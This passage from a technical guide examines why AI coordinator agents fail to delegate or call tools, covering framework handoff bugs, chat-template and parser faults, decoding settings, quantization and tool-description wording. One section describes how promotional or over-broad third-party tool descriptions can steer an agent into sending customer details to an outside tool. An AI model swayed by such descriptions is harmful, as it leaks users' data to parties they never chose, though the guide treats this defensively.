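In June 2026, the open-source framework PraisonAI adopted a stricter rule, proposed in *Agent handoff tool security boundary to prevent privilege escalation* (praisonai-triage-agent, 2026). By default, the receiving agent keeps only the tools that both agents have. This prevents a less trusted agent from gaining powers by handing work to a more trusted one, but it conflicts with a common reason for having specialists, which is to give them tools the coordinator lacks. If only the refund agent has the refund tool, a handoff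 from the coordinator would remove that tool unless the developer chose the older policy.

An earlier fault in PraisonAI lost the customer's request altogether. PraisonAI's *Agent Handoffs* describes handoffs as passing on the full conversation history, but in July 2025 a user reported that the receiving agent got no task. MervinPraison (2025), in *add user message to chat_history before LLM call to fix handoff issue*, traced this to the handoff tool searching the chat history for the latest user message before PraisonAI had added it. The tool ran during the call to the model, and PraisonAI added the message only after the call had finished. The tool returned a message that the handoff was complete but that "no specific task was provided".

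The model had made the right call, and a check for an execution event would have passed. On a later turn, the fault might have been harder to notice, because the search could have found the customer's previous message and passed that on instead. The proposed fix added the current message to the history before the call. An automated review pointed out that a failed call would then leave that message unanswered in the history, and the project closed this version of the fix without merging it.

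Similar symptoms appear in Google's software. In one ADK case that Rehman and colleagues collected, the model called `transfer_to_agent` but the target agent produced no output, because the framework had misclassified the events that agent needed and filtered them out. A forum post, *Gemini Run Live multi-agent mode doesn't sync chat history across agents*, describes a receiving agent that never got the message that triggered the transfer, but it doesn't establish why. In both cases, the receiving agent had no usable task. The section "Tracing failures that arise between agents" covers briefs that arrive but are unclear.

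### How often developers report these faults

Rehman and colleagues made the broadest count so far. They gathered 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from 21 popular multi-agent projects on GitHub, including AutoGen, CrewAI, ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, selected 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent problems, and a manual review reduced these to 944. They then sorted the problems, causes and fixes into categories they developed from the issues. They could identify a cause in only 57% of the issues and a fix in 45%.

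| Area | Share of 944 issues | Share of 540 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and workflow | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Memory | 14.7% | 11.1% |
| Tools | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Integration of components | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Communication between agents | 2.6% | 6.9% |

Faults in creating or running agents made up another 10.4% of causes, and configuration faults made up 6.3%. Coordination and handoff was the most common orchestration problem, with 62 reports. Among the tool issues, 41 involved a tool that failed while running, and 28 involved an incorrect call, such as one to a function that didn't exist.

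The most common fixes were changes to the workflow (26.0%), followed by configuration (15.0%), tool integration (11.9%) and infrastructure such as databases and memory (11.0%). "Configuration" here includes rewriting prompts, so it is broader than the software settings this section covers.

These figures show that software faults are a common and varied source of trouble in multi-agent systems, but not how often such faults explain a missing call. None of the 14 cause categories covers a model that had a working tool and didn't use it. When a CrewAI user reported that the manager model "does not seem to delegate", the researchers could classify the symptom but couldn't record the model's own tendency not to delegate as the cause. People also have more reason to file a report when they suspect the framework than when they suspect the model.

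The percentages may also describe an unrepresentative part of the collection because of how the issues were selected. In a pilot, two researchers read 500 randomly chosen issues and judged that 102, about 20%, concerned multi-agent problems. At that rate the full collection should contain roughly 4,700 such issues, but the final sample has 944. The pilot counts also imply that DeepSeek-R1 missed 20 of the 102. In the main study, the manual review covered only the issues that the model had selected, so it could not recover any that the model missed.

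### Asking for the tool by name

A developer can check for most of these faults with a short test. The test should use the configuration that failed, including the same software version, working directory and permission mode, and start from the agent that was supposed to delegate. A test started from the main coordinator, for instance, won't reveal a depth limit that affects a subagent two layers down.

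The developer first prints the model's input, or the outgoing request if a vendor hosts the model, and checks that it contains the Agent tool and the refund subagent's name and description. Anthropic's SDK also lists the available tools at startup, but it still shows the Agent tool as "Task", the name used in tool calls before version 2.1.63. A developer who searches that list for "Agent" could therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is missing. Permission rules that use the old name still work.

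Next, the developer asks for the subagent by name and gives it a harmless task, such as "Use the refund-specialist agent to look up order 5518, and don't issue a refund." One version of Anthropic's SDK guide says this guarantees delegation, but another describes it only as a request, and in the Claude Code documentation the decision is Claude's, so it is safer to assume that the model can still decline. In Claude Code, selecting the subagent with an @-mention is a stronger request.

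Finally, the developer confirms that the call names the right subagent and that messages from the subagent itself follow.

| Result | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The tool or subagent is missing from the input | Registration, file loading, tool lists, deny rules and the depth limit |
| The model calls it and the framework refuses | The error message, then permission rules and limits on concurrency or spending |
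| The model attempts a call, but nothing starts | The parser, then the framework's execution log |
| The wrong subagent starts | The name in the call, then duplicate definitions |
| The definition is present, but the model attempts no call | The chat template, then descriptions and conflicting instructions |
| The right subagent starts and receives the task | The conditions that made the original request different |

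The test would have helped in *Advice*, an issue that the user mica-c filed for OpenAI's Agents SDK. A triage agent sometimes announced that it would hand the conversation to a specialist and then didn't. A better prompt and a description of the handoff made no difference. The announcement doesn't prove that the handoff tool was available, since the agent could have learned the specialist's name from the prompt. The printed input would have shown whether the tool was available, and the raw output would have shown whether the agent had attempted a call.

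A pass shows that the call was technically possible for that agent, in that session, at that moment. The same call can still fail later if 20 other subagents are running or the budget has run out. A successful lookup doesn't prove that the subagent can issue a refund, which may need a different tool and a separate permission.

A pass also doesn't show that the model will delegate without being asked, because the explicit request may remove the obstacle that the developer is looking for. For example, a line in Claude Code's system prompt tells Opus 5 not to delegate unless asked, and naming the refund subagent counts as asking. The test then passes, but the next customer who reports a double charge without mentioning a subagent may again get only an apology.

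## Testing the software that serves the model

Suppose the developer has confirmed that the model's input contains the Agent tool and the refund subagent's description, and has asked for the subagent by name, but no structured call comes back. The next thing to test is the serving software, which turns messages into tokens before the model runs and parses the output afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI run this software for their own models, but anyone can serve an open model, and two companies running the same weights can return very different numbers of tool calls.

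### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open model from Moonshot AI, which also sells access to it. vLLM published an engineer's account of sending the same 4,000 test requests to Moonshot's service and to a vLLM server. Moonshot's service returned 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format. The vLLM server returned 248, of which 218 were in the correct format. The engineer traced the missing calls to three faults.

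The most damaging fault removed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A chat template adds this marker at the end of the prompt when the server passes it the parameter `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's template function accepted the parameter only through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passes only parameters that a function names explicitly, so it dropped this one without an error. The prompt ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. The engineer found the fault by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the resulting text to the plain completion endpoint, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then named the parameter explicitly in the function.

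Another fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. A message that consists only of a call has no ordinary text, so the history stores an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template, which was written to handle a string, printed the list into the prompt as code, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, just before the earlier call. A test with a single question and no history would have missed this. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms. A similar fault later affected Kimi K2.5. In *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks AI, which hosts the model, describes programs that sent back earlier messages with an empty reasoning field. The template printed the empty field as the word "None", and tool calls became less reliable in long conversations.

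The remaining fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead, which has no full stop, so the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise valid call. The model had often copied the short form from the conversation history, where another system had labelled earlier calls that way. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them. Fixing the two prompt faults also made the short form less common.

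After the repairs, call recall was 85.24%, call precision was 81.96%, and 76% of the calls matched the declared format. The account reports 1,007 valid calls and 318 errors in its results table, but 971 and 316 in its text. The two pairs may come from different runs, and Moonshot's repository lists 1,007. By either count, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled.

Recall here is measured against a separate run of Moonshot's own service. The model's choices are partly random, so a recall of 85% doesn't necessarily mean that the repaired vLLM server was still losing 15% of calls. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the average $F_1$ was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. The repaired server scored 83.57%, so the timing of its tool calls was about as consistent as on the official service. The main problem left was invalid calls.

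Some of those invalid calls named tools that the request didn't offer. For example, the model would call an image generator because that tool had appeared earlier in the conversation. The vLLM project describes this as a known hallucination of the model. Moonshot's official service prevents it with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an undeclared tool. This is a form of *constrained decoding*, in which the server removes the tokens that would break a rule before selecting the next one. The Enforcer was therefore partly responsible for the official service's perfect format score. A developer who compared the two services could have blamed vLLM for a weakness in the model, which is the opposite of the mistake they could have made after the first test.

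### Templates and parsers that don't match

One repair recovered most of the calls in the Kimi case, but *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) describes a case where no single repair helped. Wang and Sang served Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for programming, on vLLM with the template and parser that the general Qwen2.5 guidance recommends. They then replaced each with a version made for the Coder model and counted how many of 200 benchmark requests produced a call that the server could read.

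| | General template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| General parser | 0 | 0 |
| Coder parser | 0 | 196 |

A developer who replaced only the parser or only the template would see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the original was fine. In the original setup, 166 of the 200 responses contained a call in JSON, and the server reported no errors.

The model was writing calls without the wrapper that the parser looked for, though neither component had a bug. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 first responses from their experiments and found none that the parser should have accepted under its own rules. When they repeated the comparison on 115 simulated retail conversations, the original setup ran no calls and the repaired one ran 636. The number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance, so restoring the calls didn't clearly help the agent solve more tasks.

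The mismatch also hid differences between models. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems each, and the server reported zero calls for all five. The raw output showed that the number of responses that attempted a call the server missed rose from 0 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest. These counts are approximate because their detector makes some errors. Someone with only the server's figures would conclude that the whole family could not call tools.

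Some parsers fail only when the server streams its output in pieces. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of two open models, found that existing parsers could produce invalid calls when one piece contained more than one token. Developers should therefore test the parser in whichever mode their agent uses, streamed or complete.

### Comparing a provider with a reference service

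The 4,000 requests in the Kimi case come from a test that Moonshot built for companies that host its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the requests to a provider and compares each response with the official service's response to the same request. It reports two measures:

- *Trigger similarity* is the $F_1$ score for whether a response ended in a tool call, with the official service's choice as the correct answer. A missing turn marker lowers it, because the model calls tools too rarely.
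- *Schema accuracy* is the share of tool-call responses that fit the declared format. Calls to undeclared tools and malformed arguments lower it.

Moonshot accepts a trigger similarity of at least 80% for K2-0905, the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, and at least 73% for K2-Thinking, which is less consistent from run to run. The newest provider results in the repository are a year old, from 15 November 2025, and some providers have probably fixed their faults since. The table shows a selection of these results, including those for vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server.

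| Service | K2-0905 trigger similarity | K2-0905 schema accuracy | K2-Thinking trigger similarity | K2-Thinking schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% | At least 73% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% | At least 73% | 86.91% |
| NovitaAI | At least 80% | 100% | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 96.70% | 68.10% | 83.05% |
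| vLLM | At least 80% | 76.00% | At least 73% | 87.22% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 73.13% | At least 73% | 95.52% |
| AtlasCloud | At least 80% | 72.44% | At least 73% | 95.74% |
| Together | At least 80% | 71.96% | At least 73% | 84.63% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% | Not listed | Not listed |

Not counting Moonshot's own, 12 of 14 services passed on trigger similarity for K2-0905, and 11 of 13 passed for K2-Thinking. Schema accuracy varied much more. On K2-0905, six services scored between 72% and 76%, and five scored 100%. This may be because only some services used constrained decoding, but the repository doesn't record which ones did. AtlasCloud and DeepInfra swapped places between the two models, so a provider's result for one model is a poor guide to its result for another.

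The published counts also show whether a failing service called tools too rarely or too often. Groq's 1,042 calls were all correctly formatted, but the figures imply that it made only about 63% of the calls that Moonshot's service made, and Nebius only about 38%. On K2-Thinking, Chutes called tools too often. It called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 responses, so it matched about 98% of Moonshot's calls, but nearly half of its own calls came where Moonshot's service made none. If the shop used a provider like Nebius, its coordinator would seem reluctant to delegate, while a provider like Chutes would make it seem far too eager.

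A provider can pass both measures and still have serious faults. Trigger similarity depends only on whether a response ended in a tool call, so two calls to different tools count as agreement. Schema accuracy measures only format, so a refund request with the wrong order number passes. The comparison also treats the official service's decisions as correct, even where that service failed to call a tool when it should have.

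A provider could also lose a considerable share of its tool calls and still meet the 80% threshold. For example, if a provider calls tools as often as Moonshot's service and has the average $F_1$ of 84%, losing 8% of its calls at random in the parser would lower its score only to about 80.5%.

Other faults appear only under conditions that the test doesn't create. Fireworks found that most tool-calling failures surface after several rounds of thinking and tool use, but the verifier checks one response per request. On K2.5's launch day, Fireworks' overloaded gateway returned empty responses with a success status code, so its customers' programs didn't retry.

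Moonshot has published half of the requests, so anyone can run the test. The shop would learn more by sending its own failed conversations several times to both its provider and the official service, using the same tools and settings. A lower call rate at the provider would point to the serving software. If both services omit the call, the cause is more likely the prompt or the model.

### Decoding settings and numerical precision

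Moonshot AI released a broader verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores since K2-Thinking, and that misused decoding settings caused a significant share of them. These settings control how the server picks each token, and include temperature and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is thinking.

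The new verifier checks these settings before it runs any benchmark. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, an adaptation of that check, sends requests with the wrong values and checks that the provider rejects them. Fireworks uses Moonshot's values by default but lets developers change them. If the shop's framework set the temperature to 0 for every model, Moonshot's service would return an error, but Fireworks would return a normal-looking reply. Moonshot doesn't report how many tool calls are lost because of the wrong settings.

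Providers also save memory by *quantization*, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers, often in 4 bits instead of 16. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on agents in τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, using 456 conversations at each precision for every model and subject area. The final score of Gemma-4-31B, an open model, barely changed in telephone support, from 66.7% at 16 bits to 65.4% at 4 bits. But the share of the agent's calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Most of these calls named real tools that belonged to the simulated customer.

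The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with only two failures allowed, the gap between 16 and 4 bits grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Quantization could therefore harm a live system that tolerates few failed calls, even if the benchmark score doesn't show it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that 4-bit coding agents can keep the same final accuracy while their tool use and types of failure change.

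Quantization mostly made an existing weakness worse. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit model's calls to unavailable tools named a tool that the 16-bit model had never wrongly called. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made this mistake at 16 bits and showed no significant change at 4. Errors rose significantly in two of ten combinations of model and subject area, and 8-bit weights did almost no harm. Because these errors are calls to unavailable tools, the results don't show that 4-bit weights make an agent omit calls. To test that, a developer would need to run the failed request at both precisions and count the attempted calls in the raw output.

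### Calls written as text when thinking is off

Many models can write private reasoning, usually called *thinking*, before they answer. Developers sometimes turn it off to save time and money. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that with thinking disabled, the model occasionally writes a tool call as text in its reply to the user, and the response still ends normally. Anthropic gives no rate but says the fault is most common in work with many tool calls, such as search.

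The leaked text then stays in the conversation history and affects later turns. In the shop, a coordinator that once wrote its call to the refund subagent as text would read that message on every later turn and might repeat the mistake. Turning thinking back on mid-conversation is therefore a poor test. It is better to start from a copy of the history that doesn't contain the leaked call.

Anthropic's main advice is to keep thinking on and lower the *effort* setting, which controls how much the model thinks. For most tasks, low effort with thinking works better than no thinking and costs about the same. If thinking has to stay off, Anthropic recommends a single instruction saying that the model may write a brief sentence before a tool call, should say so when no tool fits the request, and must not include internal tags in its reply.

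Thinking can also prevent a call. Fireworks found that Kimi K2.5, under load, occasionally produced the token that ends a response while it was still planning a tool call, so the user saw some reasoning and then nothing. Fireworks fixed this by blocking that token during the thinking phase. Wang and Sang had to turn thinking off for the Qwen3 models, which otherwise used up their 2,048 tokens before reaching a call. The stop reason would show that a response hit the token limit, but a response that the model ends mid-thought can have an ordinary `stop` as its reason.

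### What Kimi K3 changed

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* explains that a Python program builds Kimi K3's token sequence directly, in place of a conventional chat template. The program gives control markers their own tokens and treats everything from users and tools as ordinary text, so a user who types something that looks like a marker can't accidentally start a new turn. vLLM also puts the results of simultaneous tool calls in the order the model made the calls. Thinking is always on in K3, and Moonshot AI tells developers to send back the complete assistant message on the next turn, not only its visible text.

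vLLM can now constrain K3's tool calls while the model writes them, which the K2 setup could not do. Even so, its engineers have occasionally seen K3 write a call in a format that its own parser doesn't expect. The list of calls then comes back empty, although simple test requests on the same server work perfectly. vLLM advises developers to test on their own traffic, to retry when the list is empty, and to consider strict tool calling, which constrains the format.

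K3's new design has no template file, which caused trouble for software that expects one. Within hours of the release, Unsloth, which publishes converted versions of open models, uploaded a community template. The developer of ChatLint, a tool for checking templates, compared the template's output with that of Moonshot's program. The outputs didn't match exactly for any of the 1,176 test conversations with tools. Many of the differences were small, such as the order of fields in a tool definition, and the comparison didn't measure whether they changed the model's behavior.

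One difference could clearly mislead the model. If it called a weather tool and a clock at the same time and the clock returned its result first, the template labelled the time as the weather tool's result. In the shop, a coordinator that looked up an order and a payment together might mistake each result for the other. It could then reasonably decide that there was nothing to refund.

The same developer offered Moonshot AI a replacement template whose output matched the program's on 24,000 random conversations. The outputs still differ when a call's arguments arrive as a JSON string, which is how OpenAI's interface returns them. The developer also found that Moonshot's program silently skips messages with the role `developer`, which OpenAI now prefers for instructions in its interface. If the shop had put "send refund requests to the refund subagent" in such a message, K3 might never have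 received it. Someone checking the rendered input would see that the instruction was missing.

### Forcing a call

If a model doesn't call a tool, the developer can try *forced tool choice*, a setting that requires the model to call either any one of the available tools or a particular one. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that for Claude, the interface writes the start of the reply so that the model begins with a call and can't write an explanation first.

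Wang and Sang provide a short script that sends a request that clearly needs a tool, checks the tool name and arguments in the response, and then repeats the request with a tool call required (a forced call). If the forced call works and the ordinary one doesn't, the model and server can produce a valid call for that tool, and the raw output of the ordinary request shows whether the model attempted one. A forced call doesn't prove that the parser for ordinary requests works, because a server may handle the two modes differently.

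The test is unavailable on several recent models. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts forced tool choice, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject the request with an error. Anthropic suggests instead naming the tool in an explicit instruction, using structured outputs, or turning on strict mode. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict mode guarantees that a call's arguments match the declared format. It can't make the model call a tool, so it wouldn't help a coordinator that answers refund requests itself instead of delegating them.

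Constrained decoding improves the format of tool calls much more than their correctness. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both on a function-calling benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, constraints raised the share of correctly formatted output by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already wrote valid calls, and constraints didn't improve their accuracy.

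Constraints can also make a model call a tool when it should decline. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of the listed tools could handle and 200 matched requests that none could. The constraint allowed only the listed tool names and "None", so the models could always decline. In English, with one line to answer in both conditions, the smallest model picked the right tool for 43.0% of the requests a tool could handle with the constraint and 16.5% without it. But it correctly declined only 35.5% of the other requests with the constraint, down from 59.0% without it.

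Compared with completely free output, the constraint reduced correct refusals in four of Lee's six combinations of model and language, by 29.5 points in the worst case. It turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of these had been unreadable before, so most of that gain came from making the output readable. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found the same trade-off with Qwen2.5. Constraints raised the 7B model's accuracy in choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, while the 3B model's score for recognising that no tool fits fell from 83.6% to 60.9% on another. These are small models, and larger ones may decline more reliably.

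Wang and Sang had better results with strict mode on Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, in 22 of 100 programming problems, the model should have called the testing tool but tried to call the function it was supposed to write. Strict mode removed all 22 errors, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61. But the agent had only one tool, so any call that strict mode permitted was to the right tool. The shop's coordinator has to choose among several tools and a plain reply. If its owners forced it to start the refund subagent, it would do so even when customers only asked about opening hours.

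Requiring the whole response to follow a set format can prevent tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some open models stopped calling tools when their answers had to follow a JSON format. The server was blocking every token that didn't fit the format, including the ones that begin a tool call. It gave no warning, and the researchers had to trace the source code to find the cause. If the shop's website needs each reply as JSON, the coordinator may be unable to delegate, however clear its instructions are. The developer can check for this by resending the same request without the format requirement.

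## Testing the descriptions and the number of tools

If the framework offered the refund subagent and the serving software works, but the raw output contains no call, the easiest thing to change is the subagent's description. The coordinator never sees the subagent's own instructions, which in Claude Code load only when the subagent runs. It has to decide whether to delegate from a name and a description that may be one sentence long.

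### How a description leads to a call

Much of the research on descriptions concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use tools from separate programs called servers, which anyone can publish. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, write an agent's choice among such tools as

$$t^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{t_i \in \mathcal{T}} P(t_i \mid q, \mathcal{M}_i)$$

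where $q$ is the user's request and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the name, description and argument format of tool $t_i$. They add a threshold, and if the right tool's probability falls below it, the model may call nothing. A real model has no explicit threshold of this kind, because it writes its reply one token at a time. But the formula separates two faults that need different repairs. A vague description can leave the right tool below the threshold, which produces an omitted call. An overly broad description of some other tool can give that tool the higher probability, which produces a call to the wrong one.

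*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 requests, each of which could be handled by any of five real tools. Of the features measured, the best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description matched the request in meaning. The researchers also replaced parts of the tool definitions with random text. For Gemini, replacing the descriptions and parameter explanations moved about 45% of selections to a different tool, while replacing only the names moved fewer.

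The seven measured features together accounted for less than 40% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from training. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text about one tool, the tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A developer can't remove such a preference by editing a description, but a better description may outweigh it.

Suppose the refund subagent's description reads "Refund specialist with expertise in payments and customer care." This identifies the subagent but doesn't connect it to the complaint of the customer with the double charge, who never used the word "refund". It also gives the coordinator no reason to delegate when it could just reply. A capable model may infer the connection anyway, but the description doesn't ensure it will.

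Descriptions like this are common. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. It found that 56% didn't make the tool's purpose clear, 89.3% lacked adequate guidance on when or how to use it, and only 10.4% were acceptable on both counts. PayPal's official server, for instance, described its invoice tool as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers as a group scored no better than community ones.

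### Rewriting the refund subagent's description

A better version might read:

> Looks up an order's payments and issues refunds. Use it when a customer reports a double charge, a wrong amount or a returned item, even if they don't ask for a refund. Don't use it for delivery times or opening hours. Include the order number. The maximum refund is 200 euros.

The new description opens with two actions instead of a role. It omits "Expertise in payments and customer care" because that phrase doesn't help the coordinator recognise a refund case. It then lists situations in the words customers use, and "even if they don't ask for a refund" covers people who only report the problem. The exclusions protect precision, since the coordinator might otherwise delegate any message that mentions an order.

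The order number is in the description because the subagent doesn't receive the customer's messages. The refund limit has its own label because some models overlook a numeric limit in the middle of a sentence. The procedure for checking the payment ledger belongs in the subagent's system prompt, where it takes up no space in the coordinator's input.

The new description contains no sample conversations. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that examples narrow what its newest models try, and recommends designing more expressive parameters instead. Hasan and colleagues found that removing examples didn't significantly lower performance for any combination of model and subject area. Anthropic has moved instructions for using Claude Code's tools from the system prompt into the tools' descriptions, which leaves fewer places for instructions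 to conflict.

### What better wording achieves

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of wording by changing the description but not the server's code. They gave the tools random identifiers as names so that GPT-4o mini could choose only by description. They then sent 100 requests for each of ten types of server. The table shows how often the model selected a tool when one quality of its description was good or poor.

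| Quality of the description | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose and conditions for use | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Complete information | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The percentages are low probably because the model was choosing among several servers, so they don't measure how often it called any tool at all. A clear purpose helped most with the briefest requests, raising selection from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with a rise from 7.2% to 16.7% for the most detailed ones. Customers often write a single line, so the shop has a lot to gain from stating when to use the subagent.

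In another test, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time on average. They compare this with a baseline of 20%, which assumes an even split, but don't report how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models' choices among equivalent tools are far from even, so the real gain for any one server could be much larger or smaller than 52 points.

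Getting a tool selected more often doesn't guarantee that more tasks succeed. Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to expand the tool descriptions in a benchmark of 231 realistic tasks, and success rates across four models rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. However, success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area, and the number of steps increased by a median of 67%. The "before" figures for three of the models come from the benchmark's original publication, which used a different web-search server. The comparison is cleanest for Qwen3-Next-80B, which the researchers ran with both sets of descriptions. It completed 15.6% of tasks with the original descriptions and 21.2% with a shortened version of the new ones that covered only purpose, guidelines and limitations.

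### Order, praise and third-party tools

A tool's position in the list can affect whether a model chooses it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to choose the first of several identical tools (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*).

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a similar effect in a preregistered experiment, whose hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each had to call one of two tools. When the descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time, so no position is best for every model. For GPT-5.4-nano, the effect disappeared when only one tool covered the region or language in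 the request. Order therefore seems to matter most when the descriptions give a model little other basis for choosing.

Wang also tested praise that made no factual claim, such as calling a tool "world-class". Adding four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of selections by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable specification raised the share only about as much as adding a single superlative. Praise also led nano to choose tools whose numeric limits were too low for the job, which it did in 51% of trials with praise and 16% without. In one task with a 300 MB file, it chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit 80% of the time.

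Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time when the limits were in ordinary sentences without praise.

In *BiasBusters*, by contrast, Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence. They compared 50 existing tools whose descriptions differed in many ways at once, while Wang added praise to descriptions that otherwise matched. Wang's experiment is therefore better evidence that praise can change a model's choice. It can't show whether praise reduces omitted calls, because the models had to call one of the tools.

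These effects make some missing calls a security problem. When the shop connects a third-party server, the publisher's tool descriptions become part of the coordinator's input. If a description claims too much or is more appealing, the coordinator may send refund requests to the outside tool instead of the shop's own subagent, whether or not the publisher intended it. The outside tool then receives any customer details the coordinator includes in the call. Faghih and colleagues found that some edits to a tool's description could drastically increase its use when it competed with alternatives.

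Warning the model is a weak defence. In Wang's exploratory tests, a system-prompt warning that some tools belonged to commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced selection of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five. The shop would do better to review third-party descriptions before the model reads them and again whenever the publisher changes them.

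### More tools and more similar tools

A long list of tools can lower accuracy because the input is longer or because more of the options are easy to confuse. Most published figures combine the two effects, although the remedies differ.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool definitions share the limited context window with the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tools' results. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before any work began. Developers in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) complained that MCP tools failed because their descriptions were too long.

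When Claude Code warns that subagent descriptions exceed 15,000 tokens, Anthropic advises shortening them and moving the detail into each subagent's system prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how delegation changes above that size, so descriptions that trigger no warning may still be too long for the model to choose well.

Guidance on the number of tools is also rough. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of MCP servers, quotes OpenAI's "soft suggestion" of fewer than 20 functions at a time and cites a study in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%. Microsoft expected newer models to handle large sets better, so neither figure is a reliable guide for current models. *The 99% Success Paradox* takes a finding about retrieved items in general and applies it to tools. When a system showed a model 100 items instead of 10, the right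 one was almost always present, but accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points. The extra items added both text and alternatives to choose from, so the result doesn't show which of the two lowered accuracy.

There is more reason to suspect that the tools are too similar than that there are too many. Blankenstein and colleagues found that the model's choice depended more on which tools were listed than on how many. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) also cites evidence that accuracy falls when developers add tools with similar meanings.

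It is easy to end up with similar tools by accident. Across 1,470 servers, Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including 32 called "search". OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when two tools have the same name, while Claude Code keeps names unique by adding a server prefix. With unique names, the model still has to choose between several tools that search the web.

Whole agents can overlap too. Microsoft gives the example of adding a GitHub agent to Magentic-One, its general-purpose multi-agent system, so that the coordinator can do the same job through the new agent, the browser or the command line. A developer who expected it to use the GitHub agent might record a failure to delegate even though the coordinator had completed the task another way. In the shop, a refund subagent and a "billing support" subagent could overlap in the same way, and merging them might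 help more than deleting ten unrelated tools.

Another remedy is to hide tools until they are needed. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) built a set of 100 tools that included near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and tools useful only at a later step. Their filter finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal and shows the model only the next one. Across 102 tasks and four models, the filter used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool and matched the success of the best alternative filter.

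When only one tool is visible, however, the filter has already made almost the whole choice. The filter also needs the goal, and every tool's requirements and effects, in a form that a program can read, and a customer's complaint doesn't come in that form. If the shop's filter misclassified the complaint as a delivery question, it would hide the refund subagent and cause the omission it was supposed to prevent.

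### Tools and skills that load on demand

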